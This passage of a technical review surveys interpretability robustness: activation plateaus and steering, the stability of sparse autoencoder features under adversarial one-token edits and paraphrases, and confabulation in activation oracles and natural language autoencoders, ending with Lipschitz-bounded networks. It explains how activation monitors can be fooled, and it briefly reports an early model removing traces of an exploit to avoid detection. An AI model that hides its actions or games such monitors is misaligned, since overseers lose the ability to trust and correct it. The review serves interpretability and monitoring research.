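| Contrastive | 2.42 | 2.29 to 2.62 |
| Most active SAE features | 2.28 | 2.14 to 2.47 |
| Found by searching for a large effect | 2.21 | 2.01 to 2.42 |
| Differences between random activations | 2.05 | 2.00 to 2.10 |
| Principal components | 2.03 | 1.94 to 2.12 |
| Random | 2.03 | 2.00 to 2.07 |

The contrastive result held in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, but the effect is small. At the contrastive median of p = 2.30, an even mixture goes only about 5% further than a pure direction before the plateau breaks. The true effect may be larger if the candidates only approximate the model's features. In a toy network with known features, p was between 3 and 3.4 (12% to 15% further), and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when the test directions were somewhat misaligned with those features.

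The researchers also found that the most responsive directions had up to about 70 times the effect of the least responsive. They first tried one threshold for all directions but abandoned it because some directions crossed it at very small angles and others never did. A plateau therefore has no single radius, and its width in one direction is a poor guide to its width in another.

They also acknowledge that plateaus might come from some general robustness learned in training, or from a mechanism that returns stray activations to the region where real activations lie. In preliminary tests, a search for directions with a high p found some that did not otherwise behave like features.

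### Basins and steering

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) make the stronger claim, in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, that the layers pull activations towards certain regions. They rotated activations through a full circle, passed each point through several layers, and measured how far the result moved per degree. It moved little around natural activations and much more in a barrier between any two of them. Artificial activations with the same mean and covariance seemed to share one basin, with no barrier between them. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the barrier was higher between a natural pair than between an artificial pair 94% to 100% of the time.

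The evidence that layers pull artificial activations toward a more natural region is less direct. Natural activations usually grow in length as they pass through the layers, while artificial ones tended to shrink at first and then gradually approached the natural rate of growth. This is consistent with a pull, but growth in length is only one sign of it.

On this account, steering (adding a fixed vector to activations to change a model's behaviour) works by moving an activation across a barrier. Finlayson and colleagues found that in Llama 3 8B Instruct, the activations of refusals and of helpful answers lay in separate basins. Moving only the activation of the first token of the reply to "Why is the sky blue?" into the refusal basin made the model refuse to answer.

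They also steered Llama 3.1 8B from English to Chinese. Their adaptive method set the steering strength for each token so that the activation landed at the slowest point of the neighbouring basin. The table shows how often the next token was Chinese.

| Steering strength | Wikipedia text | Other web text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untuned vector | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Best fixed strength | 68.1% | 74.8% |
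| Adaptive | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best strength for each token, found by trial | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Steering towards the basin did 1 to 3 percentage points better than steering with a well-tuned fixed strength, which supports the idea that basins matter for steering. But trial and error did much better on Wikipedia text, so the centre of the basin is often not the best target.

Plateaus make steering and patching experiments harder to interpret. A direction may matter even if a weak push along it has no effect, because the activation may not have reached a boundary. If a strong push has a large effect, it may have moved the activation into a different region, in which case we learn little about what the direction does at its normal strength. Testing a range of strengths helps to tell these cases apart.

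Steered activations are also artificial. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that, almost surely, no prompt produces exactly the same activation. The theorem does not give the distance to the nearest activation that a prompt does produce. If the two lie on the same plateau, the model may process them almost identically.

### Reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder

Replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction moves it by the reconstruction error. Lee and Heimersheim recount that, in earlier tests, this replacement changed GPT-2's predictions much more than a random move of the same length did. The result was worrying because it suggested that SAEs lose exactly the information the model needs.

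Lee and Heimersheim repeated the test and got the same result, but they disputed the comparison. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and hardly at all in others, but a uniformly random move spreads its length over all of them. If the model responded to only 10 of GPT-2 Small's 768 dimensions, a typical random move would have about 11% of its length in those 10. For a fairer baseline, they generated artificial activations with the mean and covariance of real ones and moved along the difference between two of them. At layer 6, these moves changed the predictions about as much as the SAE errors did, though the match varied considerably at other layers.

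Their reply weakens the claim that SAE errors are unusually harmful. But the reconstruction changes the model's predictions by the same amount whatever the baseline, so an explanation based on it may describe a model that behaves somewhat differently from the original.

SAE errors are also not random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the activation can predict about half of the error vector. A model's tolerance of random noise is therefore weak evidence that it will tolerate SAE errors.

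A small effect on the output does not prove that a reconstruction is close to the original, either. Lee and Heimersheim also extended the errors of SAEs trained to preserve the model's output, and the predictions changed little until the errors reached a length of about 50, then changed sharply. Two real activations at that layer are about 82 apart on average, so a reconstruction can be more than half that distance from the original and still barely change the predictions.

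Activations built from chosen SAE features tolerate errors less well than real ones. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) replaced the features in real activations with others that were active about equally often, and in a second version they also matched how much the features overlapped. Moving a real activation towards one of these better-matched imitations changed the output almost as soon as moving it towards another real activation. But the plateaus around these imitations were less pronounced than those around real activations, so turning SAE features on and off may leave the model less tolerant of further errors.

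### Chosen directions and larger models

Most plateau experiments use random directions or directions between activations, so they do not show how far away the nearest boundary is. In 768 dimensions, a random move typically has only about 1/28 of its length along any one direction. If a single direction could break the plateau, a random rotation of 40 degrees would typically move the activation about as far along it as a direct rotation of 1.3 degrees. The plateau in GPT-2 Small is therefore compatible with a boundary that is very close in some direction.

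Deliberately chosen changes to activations can strongly affect a model's output. In *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, Fort (2023) changed the activation of a single token and could dictate up to about 100 of the following tokens, in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. His scaling law relates the number of tokens controlled to how many activation values the attacker can change, not to how much each value changes, so it does not give the width of a plateau.

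Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, connect resistance to attack with the geometry around an input. They argue that a few extremely large entries in a language model's activations push those activations away from the points where units switch. When they attacked the token embeddings of Pythia 160M, a small language model, by changing the vectors fed into its first layer, only 6.6% of predictions survived. Setting the six largest entries to zero reduced this to 1.0% and increased the number of switching points nearby, while zeroing six random entries made little difference. Removing the large entries also halved the model's ordinary accuracy, so part of the drop may reflect general damage.

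These attacks start at the embeddings, so they do not measure the plateaus around activations inside the model. A direct test would search for the smallest rotation that leaves a plateau and compare it with the angle at which random directions leave it. None of these plateau experiments reports that comparison. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim came closest to this test by using directions found by searching for a large effect, but they were studying how directions combine.

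It is also unclear whether plateaus exist in the largest models, because the measurements stop at 9 billion parameters. The sharpening that Janiak and colleagues saw between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters suggests that larger models would have clear boundaries too, but they named Gemma as an exception to the pattern. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim later found plateaus in Gemma-2-9B, using rotation instead of interpolation.

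Hu and colleagues made random edits in two models of about 30 billion parameters, though they did not map plateaus. Random edits late in Qwen3-32B changed the margin by 0.013 on average, compared with 2.15 for equally long edits towards the activation of the original question. Random edits earlier in the network of Gemma 4 31B, equal in length to the corrections they tested, badly disrupted answers that had been right. The layers and edit sizes differ, so the contrast may not reflect a difference between the models, but evidently we cannot assume that models of this size tolerate random changes.

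## Do feature labels and text descriptions of activations survive small changes?

A change in the text that hardly affects a model's output can still switch sparse autoencoder (SAE) features on and off, which changes the labels people read. The SAE is applied to the activation itself, so its features can change even on a plateau, where the model's later layers respond little to small changes in the activation. Descriptions of activations written by language models can change in the same way, and they can also get details wrong without any change to the text.

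### One changed token

Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs for Llama 3 8B and for two sizes of Gemma 2, with 2 and 9 billion parameters. They measure the distance between two texts by the number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one into the other. For a text x with SAE features z, they look for the worst case in each direction:

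the largest distance between z and z′, where x′ is at most ε edits from x

the smallest distance between z and z₂, where x₂ is at least δ edits from x

A fragile SAE gives quite different features to nearly identical texts, or nearly identical features to unrelated ones.

Counting edits is useful only if it tracks meaning. Li and colleagues therefore assume that d edits alter the meaning by an amount m that lies between two limits:

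L₁·d ≤ m ≤ L₂·d

The upper limit is a Lipschitz condition. It is a reasonable rule of thumb, although a single edit, such as inserting "not", can reverse a text's meaning. The lower limit implies that two differently worded texts never mean exactly the same thing, so even a one-token change should change some of the features.

The experiments allowed one changed token in texts that were typically 5 to 30 tokens long, so one token was between 3% and 20% of the text. The researchers used a gradient-guided search to choose the new token. They attacked every position in turn, tried adding a token at the end, and averaged the results. They compared features by overlap, the share of the most active features that two texts have in common.

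One chosen token reduced the overlap with the original text's features to roughly 20% to 30%. When the aim was to imitate an unrelated text, one token could nearly double the overlap with that text's features. The search could also control over 60% of the individual features the researchers selected, and about 90% when it only had to switch a feature off. It consistently failed only with the features that had the lowest readings, many of which probably never activate on any text.

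Overlap can make a small change look large. Suppose the three strongest readings are 0.90, 0.51 and 0.50, and only the top two count. Lowering the second reading by 0.02 drops it to third place, which halves the overlap. Lists of the most important pixels had the same weakness. In SAEs that keep only a fixed number of readings, the SAE's own output can jump in this way, because a small change can alter which readings it keeps.

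Li and colleagues also measured what happens without an attacker. They had another language model make 50 versions of each text, each with one word replaced by a synonym. The overlap fell to between 66% and 73%, so an ordinary synonym removed about 30% of the top features. None of the selected single features switched on or off. This is weak evidence about the features that had been off, because even the deliberate search could not switch them on. But the most active features stayed on, so the synonyms must mainly have displaced weaker ones. The few strongest labels are therefore fairly reliable under ordinary rewording, but not when someone chooses the words to mislead.

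Across the two experiments, in the most successful case, one chosen token brought a text's overlap with an unrelated text to within about 15 percentage points of its overlap with a copy of itself with one word replaced by a synonym.

### Rewording whole sentences

Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, ran a broader test with paraphrases on SAEs and transcoders for five small language models: GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. They picked a target word in each sentence, reworded the text around it, and compared the 20 strongest features at the target before and after the rewording.

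The rewording had three levels. The minor level replaced one earlier content word with a synonym from WordNet, a lexical database. The medium level replaced all the earlier content words. At the major level, a language model rephrased the sentence but kept the target word.

Their measure, the Jaccard index, divides the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. If 14 of the 20 features stay on the list, the index is 14/26, or 0.54. Li and colleagues would report this as an overlap of 70%. The table gives averages over all layers for some of the models.

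| Model and tool | Minor | Medium | Major |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2, SAE | 0.37 | 0.18 | 0.13 |
| GPT-2, transcoder | 0.79 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, SAE | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 2 2B, transcoder | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, SAE | 0.66 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| Qwen 1.5B, SAE | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.20 |

An index of 0.37 means that about 11 of the 20 features survived, and 0.13 means that fewer than 5 did. The transcoder is more stable than the SAE for GPT-2 but less stable for Gemma 2 2B. Ladner and Althoff highlight drops of 73% and 95%, but these come from the worst layer of the GPT-2 SAE, the least stable tool they tested. However, all these figures are upper limits on worst-case stability, because another paraphrase might displace even more features.

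The quality of the paraphrases matters too. WordNet groups synonyms by sense, and a synonym for the wrong sense changes the meaning. For example, "depository" can replace "bank" in a sentence about money but not in one about a river. If some of the replacements used the wrong sense, part of the change in features was correct, because the meaning had changed too.

In the paper's opening example, a safety auditor reads the SAE features of a request to culture a sample with laboratory equipment, sees labels about cell biology and mould, and blocks the request. After a slight rewording, those labels disappear and the auditor lets it through. The experiment in the appendix is somewhat different. Ladner and Althoff took the activations of such rewordings, for instance with "somebody" in place of "someone", and searched the region between them for a point where the biological features were weak.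 At the point they found, all four biological features had dropped out of the top eight, while three of the original eight remained. No actual sentence produced that activation, so the experiment shows that the biological labels can all disappear within a small region of activation space, but not that a synonym is enough to fool the auditor.

### The tool or the model

Features can change because the SAE is too sensitive to a trivial difference, in which case the explanation is wrong. They can also change because the model itself handles the new text differently, and then the explanation may be right.

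Li and colleagues conclude that the fault lies in the SAE and that the attacks leave the model's own activations largely unaffected. They trained linear probes to detect one broad property in each dataset, such as whether a prompt is harmful or whether a headline is about business. The share of cases that the probes missed rose by only 0 to 4.5 percentage points on the attacked texts.

The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A probe detects movement only along its own direction, and Gemma 2 2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. Adding one odd word to a business headline doesn't change its topic either. The activation must have moved somewhat, because an SAE computes its features from the activation alone. A better test would compare the size of that move with the usual distance between the activations of similar texts. Li and colleagues also found that the model's own one-line summaries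 of the attacked texts rarely reflected the inserted token, which gives their view some further support.

Ladner and Althoff attribute part of the instability to the model. They report that GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction in 21% of the minor paraphrases. They also retrained a GPT-2 SAE to follow the model more closely across such changes, with formal bounds on its error. The SAE's top features became only slightly more stable, so the instability probably comes at least partly from the model.

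The 21% figure is also a crude measure, because a tiny change can flip the prediction from "big" to "large" when the two words are almost tied. The next word stayed the same in the other 79% of cases, yet the GPT-2 SAE lost nearly half of its top features on average. This suggests that the SAE is too sensitive, although the model can also reach the same word in different ways. The evidence so far suggests that both the tools and the models are unstable, but it doesn't show how much each contributes.

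A label can also survive a change but become less informative. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, trained an SAE on GPT-2 Small's activations for the Mary and John task. Some features responded strongly to one particular name. Removing such a feature lowered the model's preference for that name by about 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.73. When the prompts had a different form, the features still responded to the same names, but removing them had much less effect on the answer. The attention head that matters most for the task kept nearly all of its influence. A monitor watching these features would therefore have given the same readings, even though they had become less relevant to the model's behaviour. The study used one small model and an SAE trained for one narrow task, so the result may not carry over to general-purpose SAEs.

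### Models that read activations

In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) proposed training a language model to answer open-ended questions about another model's activations. Karvonen and colleagues extended this approach with activation oracles. An oracle receives a written question containing placeholder tokens, and the researchers add the activations to the oracle's internal state at those positions.

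The oracle was trained on about a million examples of three kinds. In the first, it answered questions about the instructions another model had received. In the second, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether its tone was positive. In the third, it predicted the words before or after the place where the activation came from. The right answers all come from the text, so no one has to know what the activation encodes.

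But an oracle can do well by guessing the text from the activation and answering from that guess. To test whether oracles can do more than this, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on biographies of 100 invented people. They gave these models only a name and asked the oracle about the person's favourite food, sport and so on. With the open models it was right about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for an untrained one. With Claude Haiku 3.5 it was right 35% of the time. The oracles evidently extract some knowledge that is not in the text, but Karvonen and colleagues say that oracles often guess wrongly and will answer even when their confidence is low.

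Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, tried to make oracles less vague and less likely to invent details. Their most effective change was to ask the oracle about the second half of a model's written reasoning while giving it only activations from the first half, using questions that were hard to answer from the first half's text. The new oracle improved in both respects, but Bauer and colleagues say that it still invents details frequently and that its gains in capability are marginal.

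They also found an easy way to filter the answers. On the task of naming a secret word, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When they sampled ten answers and kept only those on which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the items passed the filter. Because all ten samples describe the same activation, their agreement shows that the answer doesn't depend on chance in the sampling, but not that it would stay the same for a slightly different activation.

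### Why a false detail costs so little

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of models, one that describes an activation and one that rebuilds the activation from that description. It needs no questions and answers. Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders* explains that nobody can check a description directly, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. Training therefore uses accurate reconstruction as a proxy for a true description. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train both models on summaries written by another language model, then train them on reconstruction.

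If the original and the rebuilt activation both have length 1 and the angle between them is θ, the squared error is

‖h − h′‖² = 2 − 2·cos θ

Nothing in this formula refers to truth. A false statement costs the describing model something only if it makes the angle larger.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested descriptions written by a natural language autoencoder (NLA) in 40 conversations with a Qwen model. He took the NLA's description of one activation and had another model falsify a single claim in it, for example by changing "trademark" to "copyright". He then fed the altered description to the NLA's reconstructor.

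| Change to the description | Average increase in error |
| --- | --- |
| One claim falsified | 0.06 degrees |
| Light paraphrase, every claim kept | 1.78 degrees |
| Description of a different activation | 23.86 degrees |

A true description in other words cost about thirty times as much as a false one in nearly the same words.

The first figure is tiny because changing one word moved the reconstructor's output almost at a right angle to its existing error. The output was already wrong by about 22 degrees, and the change moved it by about 1.6 degrees. On a sphere, a sideways step of that size increases the error to only about 22.06 degrees. The squared error then rises from 0.1456 to 0.1464, about half a percent, whereas a description of another activation roughly quadruples it. Training therefore strongly favours descriptions with the right topic but barely favours those with the right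 details.

Smoothness is part of the problem here because the reconstructor gives almost the same activation for two texts that differ in one word. This is desirable when the words are synonyms, but not when one text is true and the other false.

Denamganaï then used the reconstructor to choose between descriptions, picking whichever one gave an activation closer to the real one. The original description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of other activations. Against versions of itself with one falsified claim, it won only 60.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% interval, based on 35 conversations, is 47% to 73%. A human monitor has less information than this test uses, because the monitor never sees the real activation.

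One weakness of the comparison is that Denamganaï had to assume the NLA's original description was true. If the original claim was already made up, the judge has no true version to prefer, and we should expect a result near 50%. The angle measurements depend less on this assumption, because they show that any one-word change barely affects the reconstructor's output. Mechanical word swaps raised the error by 0.05 degrees, almost the same amount as the falsified claims did.

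### Invented details

*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked how often NLA descriptions contain invented details. A language model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that the original model had read. For four NLAs that Anthropic released, the text contradicted or did not support between 76% and 93% of the claims. One text gave the real name behind the stage name Jonn Hart. The description correctly indicated that a real name was coming, but gave three different wrong names.

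An unsupported claim in a description is not always false, because it may describe what the model predicts will come next, which the preceding text cannot confirm. These percentages therefore overstate how often descriptions misrepresent the activation, although an invented name is clearly an error.

Training did not reduce such errors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had expected it to, because deleting a true claim harms the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the reconstruction improved. One likely reason is that a wrong name still indicates that a name belongs there, so a description can help the reconstructor and still mislead a person.

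The descriptions also became more informative during training. Lek and colleagues compared pairs of closely related texts, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". Another language model answered a question about one of the texts, given only a description. Early in training, the correct answer was typically about two to three times as likely with the description of that text as with the description of the other. A few hundred training steps later, it was about three to eleven times as likely. So the descriptions reflect some small changes that matter, even though most of their individual claims lack support.

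Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to requiring the reconstructor to produce a single activation. Suppose an activation can point north, south, east or west, and a description narrows this to east or west. The average of east and west is zero, the same as the average of all four directions, so the description doesn't improve the reconstruction and the describing model gets no reward. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation and trains it to remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the description shows that the original points east, so training can reward the description.

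| Claims the text contradicts or does not support | Released NLA | Repeated standard training | Flow-NLA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | – | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in useful information, but well over half of its claims still lacked support. The new reward measures how well a description predicts the activation so, like the old reward, it doesn't test whether a claim is true.

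Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, added such a check. A language model compared each description with the text and with several possible continuations, rewarding correct claims and penalising false ones. When they applied this reward throughout training, the descriptions became vague. For a text about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize, the ordinary NLA wrongly named Berkeley and Loyola University in Chicago. The NLA with the extra reward described an academic event in a "likely university setting", which is less specific but also less likely to be wrong. Using the reward only for the last 50 steps of training, after 500 ordinary steps, made the checkable claims considerably more accurate and the descriptions only slightly vaguer. The one clear drawback was that the NLA became less likely to mention concepts the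 researchers had artificially added to the activations.

The check works only for claims about the text. It neither rewards nor penalizes statements about what the model intends, which is what an auditor most wants to know. Better accuracy about the text might make those statements more accurate too, but none of these experiments shows that it does.

According to Munigety's summary of the original NLA paper, a description's theme is more reliable than its details, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. Treating stability as evidence of truth in this way helps filter out random inventions, but a describing model with a systematic bias could repeat the same mistake at every token.

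### In use

Bazzani and Mossing report that researchers commonly use NLAs to examine models before release despite these errors. While training Claude Opus 4.8, researchers at Anthropic used them to find cases in which the model appeared to be reasoning about a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's answer mentioned. When an early version of Claude Mythos Preview removed the traces of an exploit, the NLA described this as an attempt to avoid detection. Investigators can use findings like these as leads to check by other means, which is safer than taking the descriptions as proof.

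The descriptions can contain information that a model does not report when asked. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to judge the age of a blog's author, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B was more accurate when it read NLA descriptions of its own activations than when it read the text. Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, did far better from the text alone, so an auditor with access to such a model may not need the descriptions for these questions.

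Predicting behaviour on altered inputs is harder. Bazzani and Mossing cite an experiment by Karvonen and others on predicting whether a change to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. Several tools that read activations, including NLAs, gave no improvement over reading the transcript. Bazzani and Mossing also tested whether an NLA could show if a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Performance stopped improving after the first 100 training steps, and none of their changes to the method helped much. They suggest that a single activation may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different input.

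In the update on his team's priorities, Lindsey also says that translating activations into text is proving tractable and that Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools in production. He adds that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

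## How are Lipschitz-bounded networks built, and what do they cost?

One response to these instabilities is to build a network with a known limit on its sensitivity. If the upper bound on its Lipschitz constant is small enough, we can easily calculate how far an input can move before the answer could change. Most ordinary networks also have a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value, and the easy way to bound it gives numbers too large to be useful.

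### The product bound and the certificate

The easy bound is the product of the layers' constants, as in the first section's toy network. For a network F made of layers f₁ to f_K,

Lip(F) ≤ Lip(f₁)·Lip(f₂)·…·Lip(f_K)

A linear layer's Lipschitz constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, also called the spectral norm. ReLU's Lipschitz constant is 1. A network of twelve linear layers, each with a spectral norm of 3, with ReLUs between them therefore has a Lipschitz bound of 3¹², or 531,441.

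The true constant is usually much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is rarely the one that the next layer stretches most. For example, if one layer multiplies its two inputs by 3 and 1/3, and the next multiplies them by 1/3 and 3, the bound is 3 × 3 = 9. But together the two layers leave the inputs unchanged, so the true constant is 1. Computing the exact constant is NP-hard, as Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) point out in *Pay attention to your loss*, so for large networks people use upper bounds.

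Given a bound L and a margin M (the gap between the two highest class scores), the certificate is simple. In Euclidean distance, the prediction cannot change under any perturbation shorter than

M / (L√2)

The √2 appears because a perturbation can lower the top score and raise a competing score at the same time. If the list of scores moves by a distance r, the gap between two of them shrinks by at most √2·r. With a margin of 0.8, the certified radius is 0.57 for L = 1 and 0.00057 for L = 1000. Computing the radius takes a single run of the network. A stable answer can still be wrong, so researchers usually report certified robust accuracy, which counts an input only if its answer is both certified and correct.

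A large margin does not ensure robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues compare two classifiers on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2, but it fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A Lipschitz-bounded network had a certified radius of 0.24, which for L = 1 corresponds to a margin of only 0.34.

Dividing all of a network's scores by L gives a network with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 and the same answers. The margin also shrinks by a factor of L, so the certified radius doesn't change. The hard part is therefore getting a large margin relative to L, with a bound close to the true constant.

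### Keeping the bound during training

Most methods give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the product of the constants is at most 1 at any depth. Ideally the weight matrices are orthogonal, so all their singular values equal 1 and they preserve lengths. Smaller singular values would also satisfy the bound, but they would shrink the signal. A direction that shrinks to 0.9 of its length in each of 32 layers keeps only about 3% of its original length, and any margin that depends on it shrinks as well.

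The simplest method adds a penalty to the training objective for each weight matrix W:

(β/2)·‖WᵀW − I‖²

For a square matrix, this penalty is zero only when W is orthogonal. With a suitable step size, a gradient step on the penalty replaces each singular value s with s(3 − s²)/2, so repeated steps take a value of 0.5 to 0.69, 0.87, 0.98 and then 0.999. But the penalty competes with the classification objective, and there is time for only a few such steps after each weight update, so the matrices end up nearly orthogonal, with no strict guarantee.

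Parameterisation guarantees the Lipschitz bound in exact arithmetic. Training adjusts an unrestricted matrix θ, and a fixed formula converts θ into the weights that the layer uses. One formula divides θ by its spectral norm. Another is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), a matrix exponential that is always orthogonal. For a 2-by-2 matrix, θ − θᵀ contains one free number, and W is a rotation by that number of radians. Evaluating the formula and its gradient adds computation in every layer at every training step. Convolutional layers, which apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image, are harder to parameterise. Some methods have to convert each layer's input to frequencies and back.

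A third option is to start with orthogonal matrices and change the optimiser so that they stay orthogonal. Orthogonal matrices form a curved surface (a manifold), which an ordinary gradient step would leave, so the optimiser keeps only the part of the gradient that runs along the surface and follows a curve within it. In the 2-by-2 case, only the angle of rotation changes.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) used this approach to train image classifiers with up to 2 billion parameters. Following the curve exactly requires a matrix exponential at every update. But large models train with small steps, so the first few terms of the exponential's series are accurate enough, and computing them adds at most five matrix multiplications per update. To stop the small errors from building up, *LipNeXt* resets each matrix to the nearest orthogonal one after every pass through the training data.

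Brau and colleagues know of no such optimiser for convolutions. Instead of using convolutions, LipNeXt shifts some of its channels by one position so that neighbouring parts of the image can mix. This loses less than it might seem, because Hu, Hu and Fredrikson proved that a convolution on a single channel, with edges that wrap around, preserves all distances only if it has exactly one nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1, which makes it a shift with a possible change of sign.

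### Activation functions and losses

ReLU satisfies the bound but loses information. It maps both (−1, −4) and (−2, −4) to (0, 0), although the two points are a distance of 1 apart. GroupSort, an alternative activation function, sorts the numbers within small groups. It leaves both points unchanged because their entries are already in descending order. Sorting only rearranges numbers, so it never changes an activation vector's length.

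The difference affects what a bounded network can compute. Brau and colleagues report a proof by Anil and others that norm-constrained GroupSort networks can approximate any Lipschitz function. Similar networks with ReLU cannot represent the absolute value |x| while keeping a slope of size 1. A later theorem gives the same approximation result for ReLU networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output. These theorems cover functions that output a single number, and nobody has yet extended them to functions that output a list of class scores. LipNeXt takes the absolute value of some of its channels, which also preserves length.

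A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 may still have margins close to zero, and training with the usual cross-entropy objective does little to prevent this. An ordinary network can reduce its cross-entropy by making all its scores larger, but a bounded network cannot. The result of training therefore depends heavily on the multiplier applied to the scores inside the objective. Béthune and colleagues show that a large multiplier favours accuracy and a small one favours wide margins. With a well-chosen multiplier, their small bounded network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Another bounded network learned 99.96% of a set of randomly assigned CIFAR-100 labels, so the bound did not prevent a very complicated decision boundary.

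Other objectives reward a margin directly. GloRo, a training method by Leino and others, adds an extra class meaning "not certified". Its score is the runner-up's score plus L√2·ε, where ε is the desired radius. If L is 1 and the two best scores are 0.9 and 0.1, the extra class scores 0.81 for ε = 0.5, which is below 0.9, so the prediction is certified. For ε = 0.6 it scores 0.95, so the prediction is not certified. Ordinary cross-entropy over the original classes and the extra one then penalises correct answers that lack a certificate.

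Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, built one architecture that reached either 93.2% ordinary accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, depending on the loss used to train it.

### Accuracy on photographs

LipNeXt appears to have the best published ImageNet results for this kind of network. In the table, clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate network for each radius, so the two pairs of figures in a LipNeXt row come from different networks.

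| Network | Parameters | Clean (radius 36/255) | Certified at 36/255 | Clean (radius 1) | Certified at 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet, extra generated images | 86 million | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

These radii are small. Colour values here run from 0 to 1 in 255 steps, so a radius of 36/255 allows a change of 36 steps to one value, or of one step to 1,296 values, which is less than 1% of the values in a 224-by-224 image. A radius of 1 allows one-step changes to 43% of the values. Moving every value by 8 steps, as in the attacks on attribution maps, is a change of length 12.

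Bounding the Lipschitz constant lowers ordinary accuracy substantially. VGG-19, an older unconstrained network, gets about 71% right, and current ones do considerably better. The gap is much smaller on CIFAR-10. A LipNeXt with 512 million parameters, trained with added generated images, reached 92.7% clean accuracy, compared with 94.1% for an ordinary ResNet-50 in an experiment described earlier. The LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 81.7% at a radius of 36/255 and 55.8% at three times that radius.

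Larger networks can reach higher certified accuracy, but the gain per added parameter is small. In tests on 400 ImageNet classes at radius 1, quadrupling the layer width, which takes about sixteen times the parameters, raised certified accuracy from 22.9% to 30.0%. Doubling the depth from 64 to 128 layers did not help. At the smaller radius on the full ImageNet, the largest LipNeXt has 23 times as many parameters as BRONet but beats it by only half a percentage point. However, BRONet was trained with additional generated images, which might improve LipNeXt too.

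### Transformers

Attention has no global Lipschitz constant. For tokens in the rows of a matrix x, a single attention head computes

softmax(xW_Q W_Kᵀxᵀ/√d)·xW_V

Self-attention computes each token's new activation as a weighted average over the tokens, with weights that depend on products of tokens. Suppose there are three tokens that are single numbers, t, R and −R, and all the weight matrices are set to 1. At t = 0, the three tokens have equal weight in the first token's output, which is 0. The slope of that output with respect to t is (1 + 2R²)/3, which is 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Because the slope grows without limit as R increases, no single Lipschitz constant holds for every R.

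The Lipschitz constant is finite if the inputs have a maximum length. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) relies on a bound of this kind. Layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a standard spread, is instead a problem when the spread is small, because its slope grows without limit as the spread approaches zero.

Some researchers replace the dot products in attention with squared distances, but Brau and colleagues note that the resulting Lipschitz bound gets worse with longer sequences. Others remove attention altogether. *LipShiFT* (2025), for instance, describes a vision transformer that uses shifts instead.

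Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, kept dot-product attention and limited everything around it. They removed layer normalisation, divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, and capped the norm of every weight matrix after each training step. They also changed the residual connections. In the usual form, x + block(x), the bound can double at every layer even if the block's constant is only 1. With N layers, they used

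((N − 1)/N)·x + (1/N)·block(x)

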